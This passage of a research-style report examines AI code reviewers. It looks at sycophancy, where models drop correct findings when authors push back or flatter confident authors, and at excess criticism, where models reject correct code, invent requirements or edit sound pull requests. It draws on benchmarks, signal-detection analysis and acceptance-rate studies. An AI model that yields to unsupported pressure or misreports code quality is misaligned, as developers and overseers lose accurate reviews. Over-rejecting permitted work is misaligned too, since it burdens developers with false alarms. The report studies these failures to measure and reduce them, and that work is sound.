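A reviewer is right to defer when the code's author has information the reviewer lacks. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk (2026)*, a study of how developers respond to AI review comments, counted 112 discussions in which developers rejected a comment because the code was an intentional design decision, and 67 in which they rejected it because the suggestion was incorrect. Some of those developers may have been defending a bad decision, but a reviewer that never deferred would often contradict a better-informed developer.

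### "The payment provider already blocks duplicates"

The developer who wrote `pay` could reply to the double-charge comment, "Our payment provider already blocks duplicate charges." If this is true, the comment is wrong, and the reviewer should withdraw it. But the reviewer may have no access to the provider's systems, and the developer may be repeating something a colleague said two years ago.

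Ye and colleagues describe a definition of sycophancy that helps here. It compares the model with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and counts only the part of the model's shift towards the user that goes beyond the ideal one. With invented numbers, suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that the retry can charge twice. If the provider does block duplicates, 80% of authors would say so. If it doesn't, 10% would wrongly say that it does. After the author's reply, the chance that the defect is real is

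(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the author had written only "This is fine, please approve," the reviewer would have learned almost nothing. Most people believe in their own code, so authors might write that 80% of the time when the code is sound and 70% of the time when it isn't. The same calculation then gives an 89% chance that the finding is correct, so the reviewer should leave it unchanged.

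The first reply justifies some doubt but not a withdrawal, because a roughly even chance of charging customers twice is worth another question. Mao and colleagues built their tests around claims that an agent could not check from where it was. In their view, the agent should keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. For `pay`, the reviewer could answer, "Which setting blocks them? `charge` doesn't send an idempotency key, so how does the provider recognise a retry?"

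A good answer would be a link to the provider's documentation, a setting in the project's files, or a test in which the first reply gets lost and the customer still pays only once. Such evidence could still reveal a different problem. For example, the provider might refuse a second charge for the same amount on the same card within a few minutes. The customer wouldn't pay twice, but `charge` would receive a refusal instead of a confirmation, and the shop might tell someone who had paid that the payment had failed. The reviewer should then withdraw the original comment and report this problem instead.

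*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) proposes a general rule for such replies. Before reading a reply, the model writes down its own main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it is. If it was confident and the objection is vague, it keeps its position and asks for details. If it was confident and the objection is specific, it checks the objection and changes its position only if it finds an error in its claim. The reply about the provider is specific, so the model should check it.

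Bui had five Gemini models review code changes, then gave them mistaken criticism. On one benchmark (a standard set of test cases), the models turned correct work into incorrect work in 9% to 28% of cases. They almost never did so when they had written the record before reading the criticism, but a record written afterwards helped very little. Telling a model to be stubborn also reduced these reversals, but only by making it reject valid hints too. Bui's test used criticism of good work, whereas the developer who wrote `pay` is defending bad work, so a team would need to test the rule on developers' replies before relying on it.

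If the author never answers the question, the reviewer can leave the finding open without repeating it, and note that the author says the provider blocks duplicates but has not shown how. Whoever approves the change can then decide whether to accept that risk. Marking the comment as resolved would hide that nobody had checked the author's claim.

### Where flattery comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot first on a vast amount of text, to predict the next word, and then on examples of instructions with good responses. In a later stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

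That last stage could easily teach flattery. A person might compare two reviews of `pay`, one that praises it and one that warns about a double charge. If they don't know how payments work, the warning may seem fussy and the praise helpful. Over thousands of such comparisons, the model would learn to praise code. The best-known support for this explanation comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic response, and that the models developers train to predict people's preferences did too.

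The best-known public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models. Ye and colleagues quote the company as calling the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattering users that February, so a written rule was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI was describing a general chatbot, and a code reviewer built on the same model might have behaved differently.

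By 2026, researchers were close to a consensus that preference training was the primary cause of sycophancy. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of 106 researchers agreed. Yang and colleagues then tested the idea on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which gave nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

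This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of flattery, but it doesn't rule out that preference training contributes. Larger models may behave differently. Much of the instruction-stage data also came from other chatbots that had already gone through preference training, so the models may have picked up habits from it indirectly. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* found that preference training increased sycophantic failures in mathematics. Preference training can probably add to flattery, but a company that fixed only this stage would leave much of the problem in place. Whether training a reviewer on developers' reactions to its comments also adds to flattery is a separate question.

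### A study of code smells

The most direct evidence about code comes from *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026). A code smell is a sign of poor design that makes code harder to maintain, such as an overly long function. It is not a defect, since the program may still work correctly. The study covered four smells, with 175 code samples for each. About 18% of the samples had the smell in question.

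The study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B, a general chatbot, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a programming model. A neutral prompt asked the model to rate the severity of the code smell from "none" to "critical". Three biased prompts insisted that the code was clean. One said that the user was "100% confident" of this, another that the code followed all the principles of good design, and the third that a static analyser had found nothing. The code stayed the same throughout.

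Fahad and colleagues then tried an evidence-first prompt. They included the user's claim but labelled it unverified, and had the model check the code for a list of signs, with the rating based on how many it found. The ranges below cover both models and all four smells.

| | Biased prompts | Evidence-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed ("decision flips") | 38–73% | 12–46% |
| Agreement that the code was clean ("false alignment") | 78–100% | 21–69% |
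| Recall | 0–58% | 35–63% |
| Precision | 0–72% | 18–74% |

False alignment exceeded 90% in 14 of the 24 combinations of model, code smell and biased prompt. The claim about the static analyser was the most damaging overall. It reduced both models' recall to zero on feature envy, a smell in which a function relies more on another part of the program than on its own. This matters in practice because AI reviewers routinely receive static analysis results, and a clean result from a tool that doesn't check for a problem is no evidence that the problem is absent.

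The figures are less alarming than they look, however. Fahad and colleagues define false alignment as the share of biased prompts with which a model incorrectly agrees. But if only 18% of the samples had a smell, a model could wrongly call the code clean in at most 18% of cases. A rate of 100% is possible only if the count includes clean samples, where agreeing with the user was correct.

The flip rate has a similar problem, because it doesn't measure how much harm the biased prompts did. Qwen changed its verdict on feature envy in 127 of 175 samples, each time to "none", so its verdicts clearly followed the message and not the code. But if about 32 of the 175 samples had the smell, at least 95 of those changes removed a false alarm. On the same assumption, the neutral prompt produced at most 80 correct verdicts, and the biased prompts produced about 143. The biased prompts made the model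 right more often but useless for finding feature envy, because it never reported any.

The biased prompts also told the models which answer to give, by asking them to assign a severity of "none". Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be obedience. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover (2025)* used a gentler nudge, adding comments to code in five programming languages and asking models to grade it. Comments that declared the code correct typically raised the grade, and so did longer variable names. All the models it tested were susceptible, and larger ones were not reliably better. (The author of `pay` could perhaps earn a better grade by renaming `data2` to something longer, with the double charge still in place.)

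The evidence-first prompt helped, but unevenly. Qwen's recall for large classes that do too many jobs rose from 3% under the static-analyser claim to 56%. For classes that hold data and do little else, its precision was 18%, about what it would get by flagging samples at random. The new prompt also changed several things at once, including dropping the direct request to answer "none", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from examining evidence first.

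Fahad and colleagues also classified the words in the models' explanations as hedging, sycophantic or structural (technical terms about the code's design). The evidence-first prompt raised the structural share to between 93% and 100%, which they take as a sign of better-grounded reasoning. But when Qwen missed every case of feature envy after the user claimed to be "100% confident", its explanations were already 99% structural, so a review full of technical terms may still be sycophantic.

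### When the author pushes back

Other experiments let the model answer first and then argue with it. None of these concerns code review, but the setup resembles an author replying to a review comment. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, tested models this way on mathematical and medical questions. *PARROT (2025)*, a later benchmark paper, reports that SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but that most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Pulipaka and colleagues object that SycEval labels any change of answer as sycophancy. By that standard, a reviewer would be flattering the author if it dropped the false comment about an endless loop after the author pointed to the limit of three attempts.

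Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, distinguished good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The first answer was right about half the time. When asked neutrally to assess a different answer given without reasons, the models abandoned 16% of their correct answers. When the user just said "The answer should be C", they abandoned 76%. A full written argument for the wrong answer persuaded them in only 45% of cases.

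This comes close to the counterfactual test, because the two short messages differed only in wording and neither gave any reasoning. However, the models may have taken "should be" as an instruction, as with the code smell prompts. They also gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, even after the bare assertion (93% against 76%), so they still distinguished between the two to some extent.

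Seven of the eight models were also more likely to accept a challenge when it came as a user's reply than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its correct answers after a reply and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. Kim and Khashabi recommend putting the disagreement to the model as a comparison in a new session. An AI reviewer's makers could do this by giving a fresh copy of the model the code, the double-charge comment and the author's objection, without saying which position was the model's. The multiple-choice questions never depend on facts that only the user knows, but a code review can, so the fresh copy would still need a way to ask about the payment provider.

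Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in conversations with five user messages each. Flattery failures, most commonly yielding to pressure, still occurred in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke them. No model refused to change its mind when the user produced real evidence. Failures were least frequent in conversations about science and technology, which is mildly encouraging for code review. But 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a team that checks only an AI reviewer's first comments, and not its replies to the author, could miss most of the flattery.

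### One word for different behaviours

Ye and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" has come to cover so many behaviours that researchers can't safely compare their results. SycEval ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, and *ELEPHANT* ranked Gemini as the least. Both could be right, since one measures surrender to factual objections and the other measures things like excessive reassurance in personal advice. (Researchers also disagree about the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues use SycEval's term "progressive sycophancy" for a change from a wrong answer to a right one, while Ye and colleagues describe it as agreeing with a user who is wrong.)

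Their survey found the same disagreement among experts. Of the 106 researchers, 94% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they agreed only weakly when rating 24 behaviours. Dropping a correct answer under pressure received the highest average rating. Subtler behaviour towards the user as a person, such as softening feedback or leaving out criticism, averaged close to neutral. A general test of sycophancy might therefore miss a reviewer's failure to mention the double charge to spare the author's feelings, although this could cost the shop as much as dropping a correct finding under pressure.

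Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that flattery is supposed to win someone's approval, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the responses. They suggest narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that leave people out. This gap matters less in code review, where a missed double-charge bug does the same harm whether or not the code's author felt flattered, but it would matter for any claim that developers prefer a flattering reviewer.

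The percentages from these studies have different meanings, as the table shows.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fahad and colleagues | 38–73% | Verdicts on code that changed with the user's claim, including changes that removed false alarms |
| SycEval | about 58% | Changes of answer after an objection, most of them improvements |
| Kim and Khashabi | 76% | Correct answers abandoned after a bare assertion |
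| Pulipaka and colleagues | 26–64% | Conversations designed to provoke flattery in which the model failed at least once |

These numbers don't show that models flatter more about multiple-choice questions than about code, or that an AI reviewer would back down three times out of four. None of these studies reports the share of real defects that an AI reviewer reports after a neutral message but leaves out when the author merely sounds sure. That figure would help a team decide whether to trust the reviewer.

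## Whether a stricter reviewer is a better one

An AI reviewer that is told to be stricter will object more often and catch some defects it would otherwise have let pass. But if it has not become better at telling defective code from sound code, it will also raise more false alarms.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the mid-twentieth century, separates a reviewer's strictness from its ability to tell defective changes from sound ones. It assumes that the reviewer finds some amount of evidence of a defect in each change and objects when that amount passes a threshold. It usually finds more evidence in defective changes than in sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The less they overlap, the better the reviewer can tell them apart. A strict reviewer has a low threshold, so it objects on weak evidence.

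Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it objects to. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and c measures the threshold. The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

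A d′ of 0 means the reviewer objects to sound code as often as to defective code, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means it objects readily. The formulas assume that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and defective changes, which may be only roughly true of code.

The imaginary reviewer described earlier objected to 12 of 20 defective changes (60%) and 18 of 80 sound ones (22.5%). Its d′ is 0.25 − (−0.76), or about 1.0, and its c is about 0.3. The table compares the results of changing only its threshold with those of improving its discrimination.

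| Reviewer | d′ | c | Defects reported (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.3 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Stricter | 1.0 | −0.3 | 16 | 35 | 31% |
| More lenient | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Better discrimination | 2.0 | 0.3 | 15 | 8 | 65% |

The stricter version finds four more defects and raises 17 more false alarms. The version with better discrimination finds three more defects and raises 10 fewer. (Caution alone would not get this reviewer to 8 correct comments out of 10, the example used earlier. On these assumptions, that would take a d′ of about 1.7.)

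Whether a stricter model is more accurate depends on where it started. Dong and colleagues describe two small models that had to decide when to call an external tool. Both scored about 65%, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. The researchers also shifted several models' thresholds by altering their internal activity, without significantly changing their discrimination. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too eager.

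### Correct code that models rejected

Many models have rejected code too readily. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. They asked five models, which could not run the code, whether each solution met the written requirement.

Jin and Chen tested each model with three prompts. The shortest required only a yes or no, the second also required an explanation, and the longest added a corrected version if the answer was no. They treat "the code is correct" as the positive answer, so they call accepting buggy code a false positive and rejecting correct code a false negative, the reverse of the usage in this report.

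The figures below come from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises. The error rates are Jin and Chen's, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Model and prompt | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explain and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 8.5% | 25.6% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
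| Gemini 2.0 Flash, explain and fix | 5.5% | 34.1% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 17.1% | 57.3% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explain | 6.7% | 86.6% | 0.4 | −1.3 |

Gemini's results are almost a pure change of threshold. The longest prompt made it stricter and left its discrimination where it was.

Claude's discrimination seems to improve slightly, but the evidence is thin. It missed four buggy functions with the short prompt and one with the longest, a difference of three tasks. Jin and Chen later report another set of results for the longest prompt, with 1.9% misses and 46.0% false alarms. These give a d′ of about 2.2, lower than with the short prompt. Claude is stricter with the longest prompt in both sets of results.

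Llama became a stricter but worse reviewer when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its verdicts. It caught 17 more buggy functions but rejected 48 more correct ones. It now rejected 142 of the 164 correct functions, so its objections contained very little information about whether a function was buggy. Someone who looked only at recall, which rose from 83% to 93%, would have thought Llama had improved.

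GPT-4o changed the most. Its false alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 26% with the shortest prompt to 73% with the longest, while its misses fell from four functions to none. A hit rate of 100% makes d′ infinite, but with a common correction that adds half a case to each count, GPT-4o's d′ falls from about 2.6 to 2.1. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation, however, made it more lenient on HumanEval, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

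These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, and a model writes its answer in order, so the explanation usually came too late to make the verdict more careful. A request to explain and fix what is wrong may also imply that something is wrong.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14.1% invented a requirement, 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as stopping one item too early), and 11.7% misread the requirement. A comment that `pay` is defective because it doesn't email a receipt would be an invented requirement.

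Complaints about style and speed were rare, so most of these false alarms were not exaggerated nitpicks. A team could not get rid of them by telling the model to ignore formatting, which the longest prompt partly did already. Asking for a specific input that fails would probably help more, because the developer can then check the claim. (Jin and Chen themselves reduced false alarms by running the models' proposed fixes.)

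The hit rates are also somewhat generous, since they count any rejection of a buggy function as a success. With the longest prompt, the models' explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of correct rejections, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o judged whether the bug types matched, and bug types can be debatable, but some of the correct rejections were probably lucky guesses. When reviewing code, GPT-4o also contradicted itself 61 times, nearly always by rejecting a function and then describing it as correct.

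### When most code is correct

Half of the functions in Jin and Chen's test were buggy, which made the models' objections look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose Claude has the same error rates as on HumanEval but reviews 1,000 functions of which only 10% are buggy.

| | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy functions rejected (of 100) | about 98 | about 99 |
| Correct functions rejected (of 900) | about 236 | 324 |
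| Precision | 29% | 23% |

On the original test, where half the functions were buggy, precision was 79% with the short prompt and 73% with the longest. Precision is lower here because there are nine correct functions for every buggy one, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits, although Claude is no worse at judging any single function.

The stricter prompt finds about two more bugs but raises about 88 more false alarms. That might be acceptable for code that charges customers' cards, if developers kept reading after the first few dozen false alarms. For most code, the extra false alarms would far outweigh the benefit of finding two more bugs.

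Newer models have since replaced all five, and the tasks were short exercises, not changes to large systems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All had passed the project's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels marked 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole project and run code. The study varied only the model and its "effort" setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering.

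| Model and effort | Misses (of 55) | False alarms (of 35) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These reviewers erred in the opposite direction from the older models, wrongly accepting far more changes than they wrongly rejected. That doesn't show that newer models are more lenient in general, because the prompt told them to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a fault that mattered, and the faults were subtle enough to have passed the usual tests. The labels may also have been too harsh. A model that checked them judged that, for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original request did not require what the failing test checked for.

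Other instructions still make current models edit sound code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked coding agents to review pull requests and fix any problems the pull requests introduced. When there was nothing to fix, the agents edited the code anyway in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The test had only five sound pull requests, some of the edits may have been harmless, and Wynter's company sells a competing checker.

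Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5.5. It rejected at most 3 of 35 correct changes when Shen and colleagues asked for a verdict, but edited sound code in most runs when Wynter asked it to fix problems. The tasks differed in other ways, but a team that wants fewer false alarms should probably review its instructions before it replaces the model.

### Whether flattery and excess criticism are opposites

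Any cure for flattery will cause more false alarms if reviewers differ only along a scale from flattering to fault-finding, with a good reviewer somewhere in the middle. This assumes that one threshold governs all of a reviewer's comments, that flattery results from setting this threshold too high, and that the reviewer's ability to tell real problems from false ones stays the same.

There is some good evidence for it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, the study in which comments inside the code changed its grade, included correct and incorrect solutions to 200 Python problems. The hit and false alarm rates for GPT-4o give these results:

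| Comment added to the code | Incorrect code rejected | Correct code rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 15% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| "correct code" | 51% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| A beginner wrote it | 71% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The comments changed how much evidence GPT-4o needed before it objected, but hardly changed its ability to tell correct code from incorrect code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found the same pattern when eight models looked for security faults in three programming languages. The text around the code moved recall and the false alarm rate up or down together, while precision barely changed. In experiments like these, flattery and excess criticism look like the result of moving one threshold in opposite directions.

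But in these experiments, a model must accept or reject a whole function, so it has to combine everything it noticed into a single verdict. A code reviewer writes separate comments, and can be strict about one subject and lenient about another. The review of `pay` that criticises the name `data2` and overlooks the double charge is both too critical and too favourable. Lowering the threshold for every comment might only add a complaint about the name `attempt`.

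A single verdict can involve two decisions, whether a change has a defect and whether that defect justifies rejecting it. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times across all settings, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the change wrong. Some of those acceptances may have been sensible, given the doubts about the labels. Still, giving a known defect too little weight is a different fault from missing it, and a general push for strictness doesn't distinguish between the two.

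Flattery also makes a reviewer's threshold depend on what the author wants. A reviewer that demands strong evidence from everyone will miss defects, but it applies the same threshold to every author. GPT-4o's threshold depended on something like the author's wishes, since it was 0.7 for code labelled correct and 0.1 for code labelled as a beginner's. No single threshold describes such a reviewer, because it is too easy on confident authors and too hard on modest ones. Its average threshold could still look reasonable.

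Making the reviewer stricter for everybody would leave that difference in place. Suppose a team lowers GPT-4o's threshold for rejecting code until code labelled "correct code" gets the same scrutiny that unlabelled code got before. If the model's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code stays the same, it would reject 25% of correct unlabelled code instead of 15%, and 32% of a beginner's correct code instead of 20%. Confident authors would still get the easiest reviews, and everyone else would get more false alarms.

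The two ideas overlap in one case. If a company sets its reviewer's threshold high for everybody because developers dislike criticism, the leniency is a sort of flattery, and lowering the threshold would reduce it.

Excess criticism does not always come from a low threshold for commenting. A model may misread a requirement, or invent one, and flag correct code with high confidence. Raising the threshold would not remove that false alarm, but reading the requirement correctly would.

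### When a team has to choose

A reviewer has to trade missed defects against false alarms when it lacks the information that separates sound code from defective code. Suppose 100 changes each retry a payment in the same way as `pay`. The `charge` function, which is in another file, sends an idempotency key in 70 of them and omits it in the other 30. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has the same evidence in every case, so any threshold makes it warn about all 100, with 30 hits and 70 false alarms, or about none, with 30 misses. If it opens the file that contains `charge`, it can report the 30 defects without raising any false alarms.

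Shen and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind. Going from low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong changes with no extra false alarms, and it typically ran more tests and used more tools. Haiku caught 8 more wrong changes at the same step but raised 5 more false alarms, so its estimated d′ fell. At high effort, Haiku caught 7 more wrong changes and raised 3 fewer false alarms than at medium. With only 35 correct changes, a few cases either way would alter these estimates.

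Instructions can also improve a model's ability to tell flawed code from sound code. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave models 48 pairs of programs that test trading strategies on past prices, with a flaw planted in one program of each pair. When asked generally to find problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash identified 73% of the flaws but also objected to 94% of the sound programs. When the prompt listed eight kinds of flaw and mentioned that sound programs were common, the model identified every flaw and raised no false alarms. The list covered exactly the flaws the researchers had planted, an advantage no team has with its own code, but the result shows that missed flaws and false alarms can fall together.

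Telling the same model to act as a "skeptical reviewer" was less useful. Adding this role to the better prompt raised false alarms from 0 to 5 out of 48, and it could not improve detection because the model was already catching every flaw.

A reminder that most code is sound could reduce false alarms, but models may overreact to it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models what share of a set of texts came from AI before asking them to judge each one. Most of the models trained as assistants shifted their answers by more than the information justified. A code reviewer that did the same would become too reluctant to object.

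Direct attempts to remove sycophancy can overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar problem in older models that researchers had trained on examples of resisting users' errors. When a user correctly pointed out a mistake, these models accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time.

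The same paper's training method did better on both counts, producing models that resisted false claims and still accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) got a similar result without retraining, by having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence. With `pay`, the reviewer would consider what it would conclude if the author had written "I'm worried about this loop" instead of "it's ready to merge". Neither paper tested code review, but both methods reduce the influence of the author's opinion without simply making the model more suspicious, so they need not produce more false alarms.

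## What it means when developers accept a comment

Most field studies track, in some form, how often developers accept an AI reviewer's comments, which is much easier than measuring the reviewer's precision or recall. Reported acceptance rates range from under 1% to 74%, largely because researchers count different things.

### What researchers count

Suppose the developer who wrote `pay` agrees with the double-charge comment. They might reply "fixed", change the code, or mark the thread (the comment and its replies) as resolved. They can do any of these without the others, and researchers have used each as a sign of acceptance.

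Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit had posted on 239 public projects, then read the replies to the 31,073 that a developer had answered. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* counted resolved threads for three AI reviewers: GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, and OpenAI's Codex. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined how code changed after comments from AI reviewers that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. They used one language model to pick out the comments that made specific suggestions and another to judge whether later edits dealt with them. They did the same for human comments on the same projects.

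Companies have published figures too. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites one from the appliance maker Beko. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags code that violates the company's written best practices.

| Reviewer | What counts as acceptance | Out of which comments | Rate |
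|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit (Lin and colleagues) | A reply that agrees to act, now or later | The 9% that got a reply | 36.4% |
| Copilot (*Go Home Copilot*) | A thread marked as resolved | All 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor (same study) | A thread marked as resolved | All 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex (same study) | A thread marked as resolved | All 2,267 | 54.8% |
| Four GitHub Actions reviewers (Sun and colleagues) | Edits to the same file that deal with at least one suggestion, as judged by a model | 4,486 in English, on merged pull requests | 0.9–19.2% |
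| People on the same projects (same study) | The same | 1,166, chosen in the same way | 60% |
| Beko's reviewer (cited by Alenezi) | A "resolved" comment | Automated comments | 73.8% |
| Google's AutoCommenter (cited by Asada and colleagues) | A "resolved" comment, by estimate | Comments on breaches of best practice | About 40% |

Atlassian has also evaluated its reviewer, RovoDev, in everyday use. According to Lin and colleagues, that study treated later code changes as a sign of acceptance. Kla Tantithamthavorn, a co-author, also worked on the CodeRabbit study, which defined acceptance differently.

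### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Each rate in the table depends on what the researchers counted and what they left out, so the table doesn't show that Beko has the best reviewer.

Developers did not reply to about 91% of CodeRabbit's comments. The share of all comments they accepted could be anywhere from 3.4%, if they ignored every unanswered comment, to 94%, if they quietly fixed them all. The 36.4% acceptance rate among comments with replies is a good estimate for all comments only if developers who reply are as likely to accept as those who don't. That seems doubtful, because a developer who agrees can just make the change, while one who disagrees may feel they owe an explanation.

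The method for sorting replies was also biased towards rejection. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest. The model had to count a reply as a rejection if it neither agreed to act nor called in a colleague. A developer who replied "How could the customer pay twice?" would count as rejecting the comment, even if they later fixed the defect.

A resolved thread shows only that someone closed it. Developers may close threads to tidy the page, and some projects do not allow a merge until every thread is closed. In the *Go Home Copilot* data, AI agents had closed 1,627 of the threads. Developers also accepted comments without closing the thread, as they had in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions the researchers read.

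Sun and colleagues set a stricter test by counting only edits made to the same file before the merge, which excluded fixes in other files or later pull requests. They also included comments that nobody could act on. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion, only summaries or vague advice such as to test thoroughly. Without such comments, the AI reviewers' rates rise to between 1% and 25%, and the human rate rises to 75%. Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with quality, since developers probably find it harder to ignore a colleague who can withhold approval. The tools also mostly used models that are now several generations old.

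Even the three rates from *Go Home Copilot* are hard to compare, because the reviewers commented on different subjects. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or alternative approaches. Across all three reviewers, developers accepted about 67% of comments on functionality and 74% of comments on maintainability. This difference could explain most of Copilot's lead over Cursor, but not Codex's much lower rate.

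A single edit can also count as accepting several comments. Asada and colleagues studied Kleene, an AI reviewer that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own changes before opening a pull request. Kleene recorded a code change for 190 comments based on the company's own review rules, but 58 of these were on the same file and line as a comment from another part of the system that also had a recorded change. In its automatic mode, Kleene makes the repair itself and records the outcome without asking the developer, so it can reach a high acceptance rate without a developer accepting any comments.

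Some researchers look instead at whether developers merge the whole pull request. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests from AI coding agents. Developers merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But the gap may exist because maintainers don't bother to comment on pull requests they don't want. The noise measurement doesn't settle this, because the researchers searched for keywords in the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests and didn't compare them with merged ones.

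### Why developers reject comments

Developers' stated reasons for rejecting comments are more useful than the rejection rate. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort 17,500 rejections by the main reason:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the design deliberately | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write it another way | 18.3% |
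| The comment was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| The developers had already dealt with the matter | 4.7% |

More than half of the rejected comments were therefore not strictly false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended handling errors in a new function, and the developer replied that they were still building a prototype and had left this out on purpose. In another, it warned about styling code in a pull request that was only meant to reorganise one component. One of the false alarms was a "critical" warning that a web page would keep loading results forever. The developer answered that the server decides whether there is another page to load. This prevents an endless loop, much as the limit of three attempts does in `pay`.

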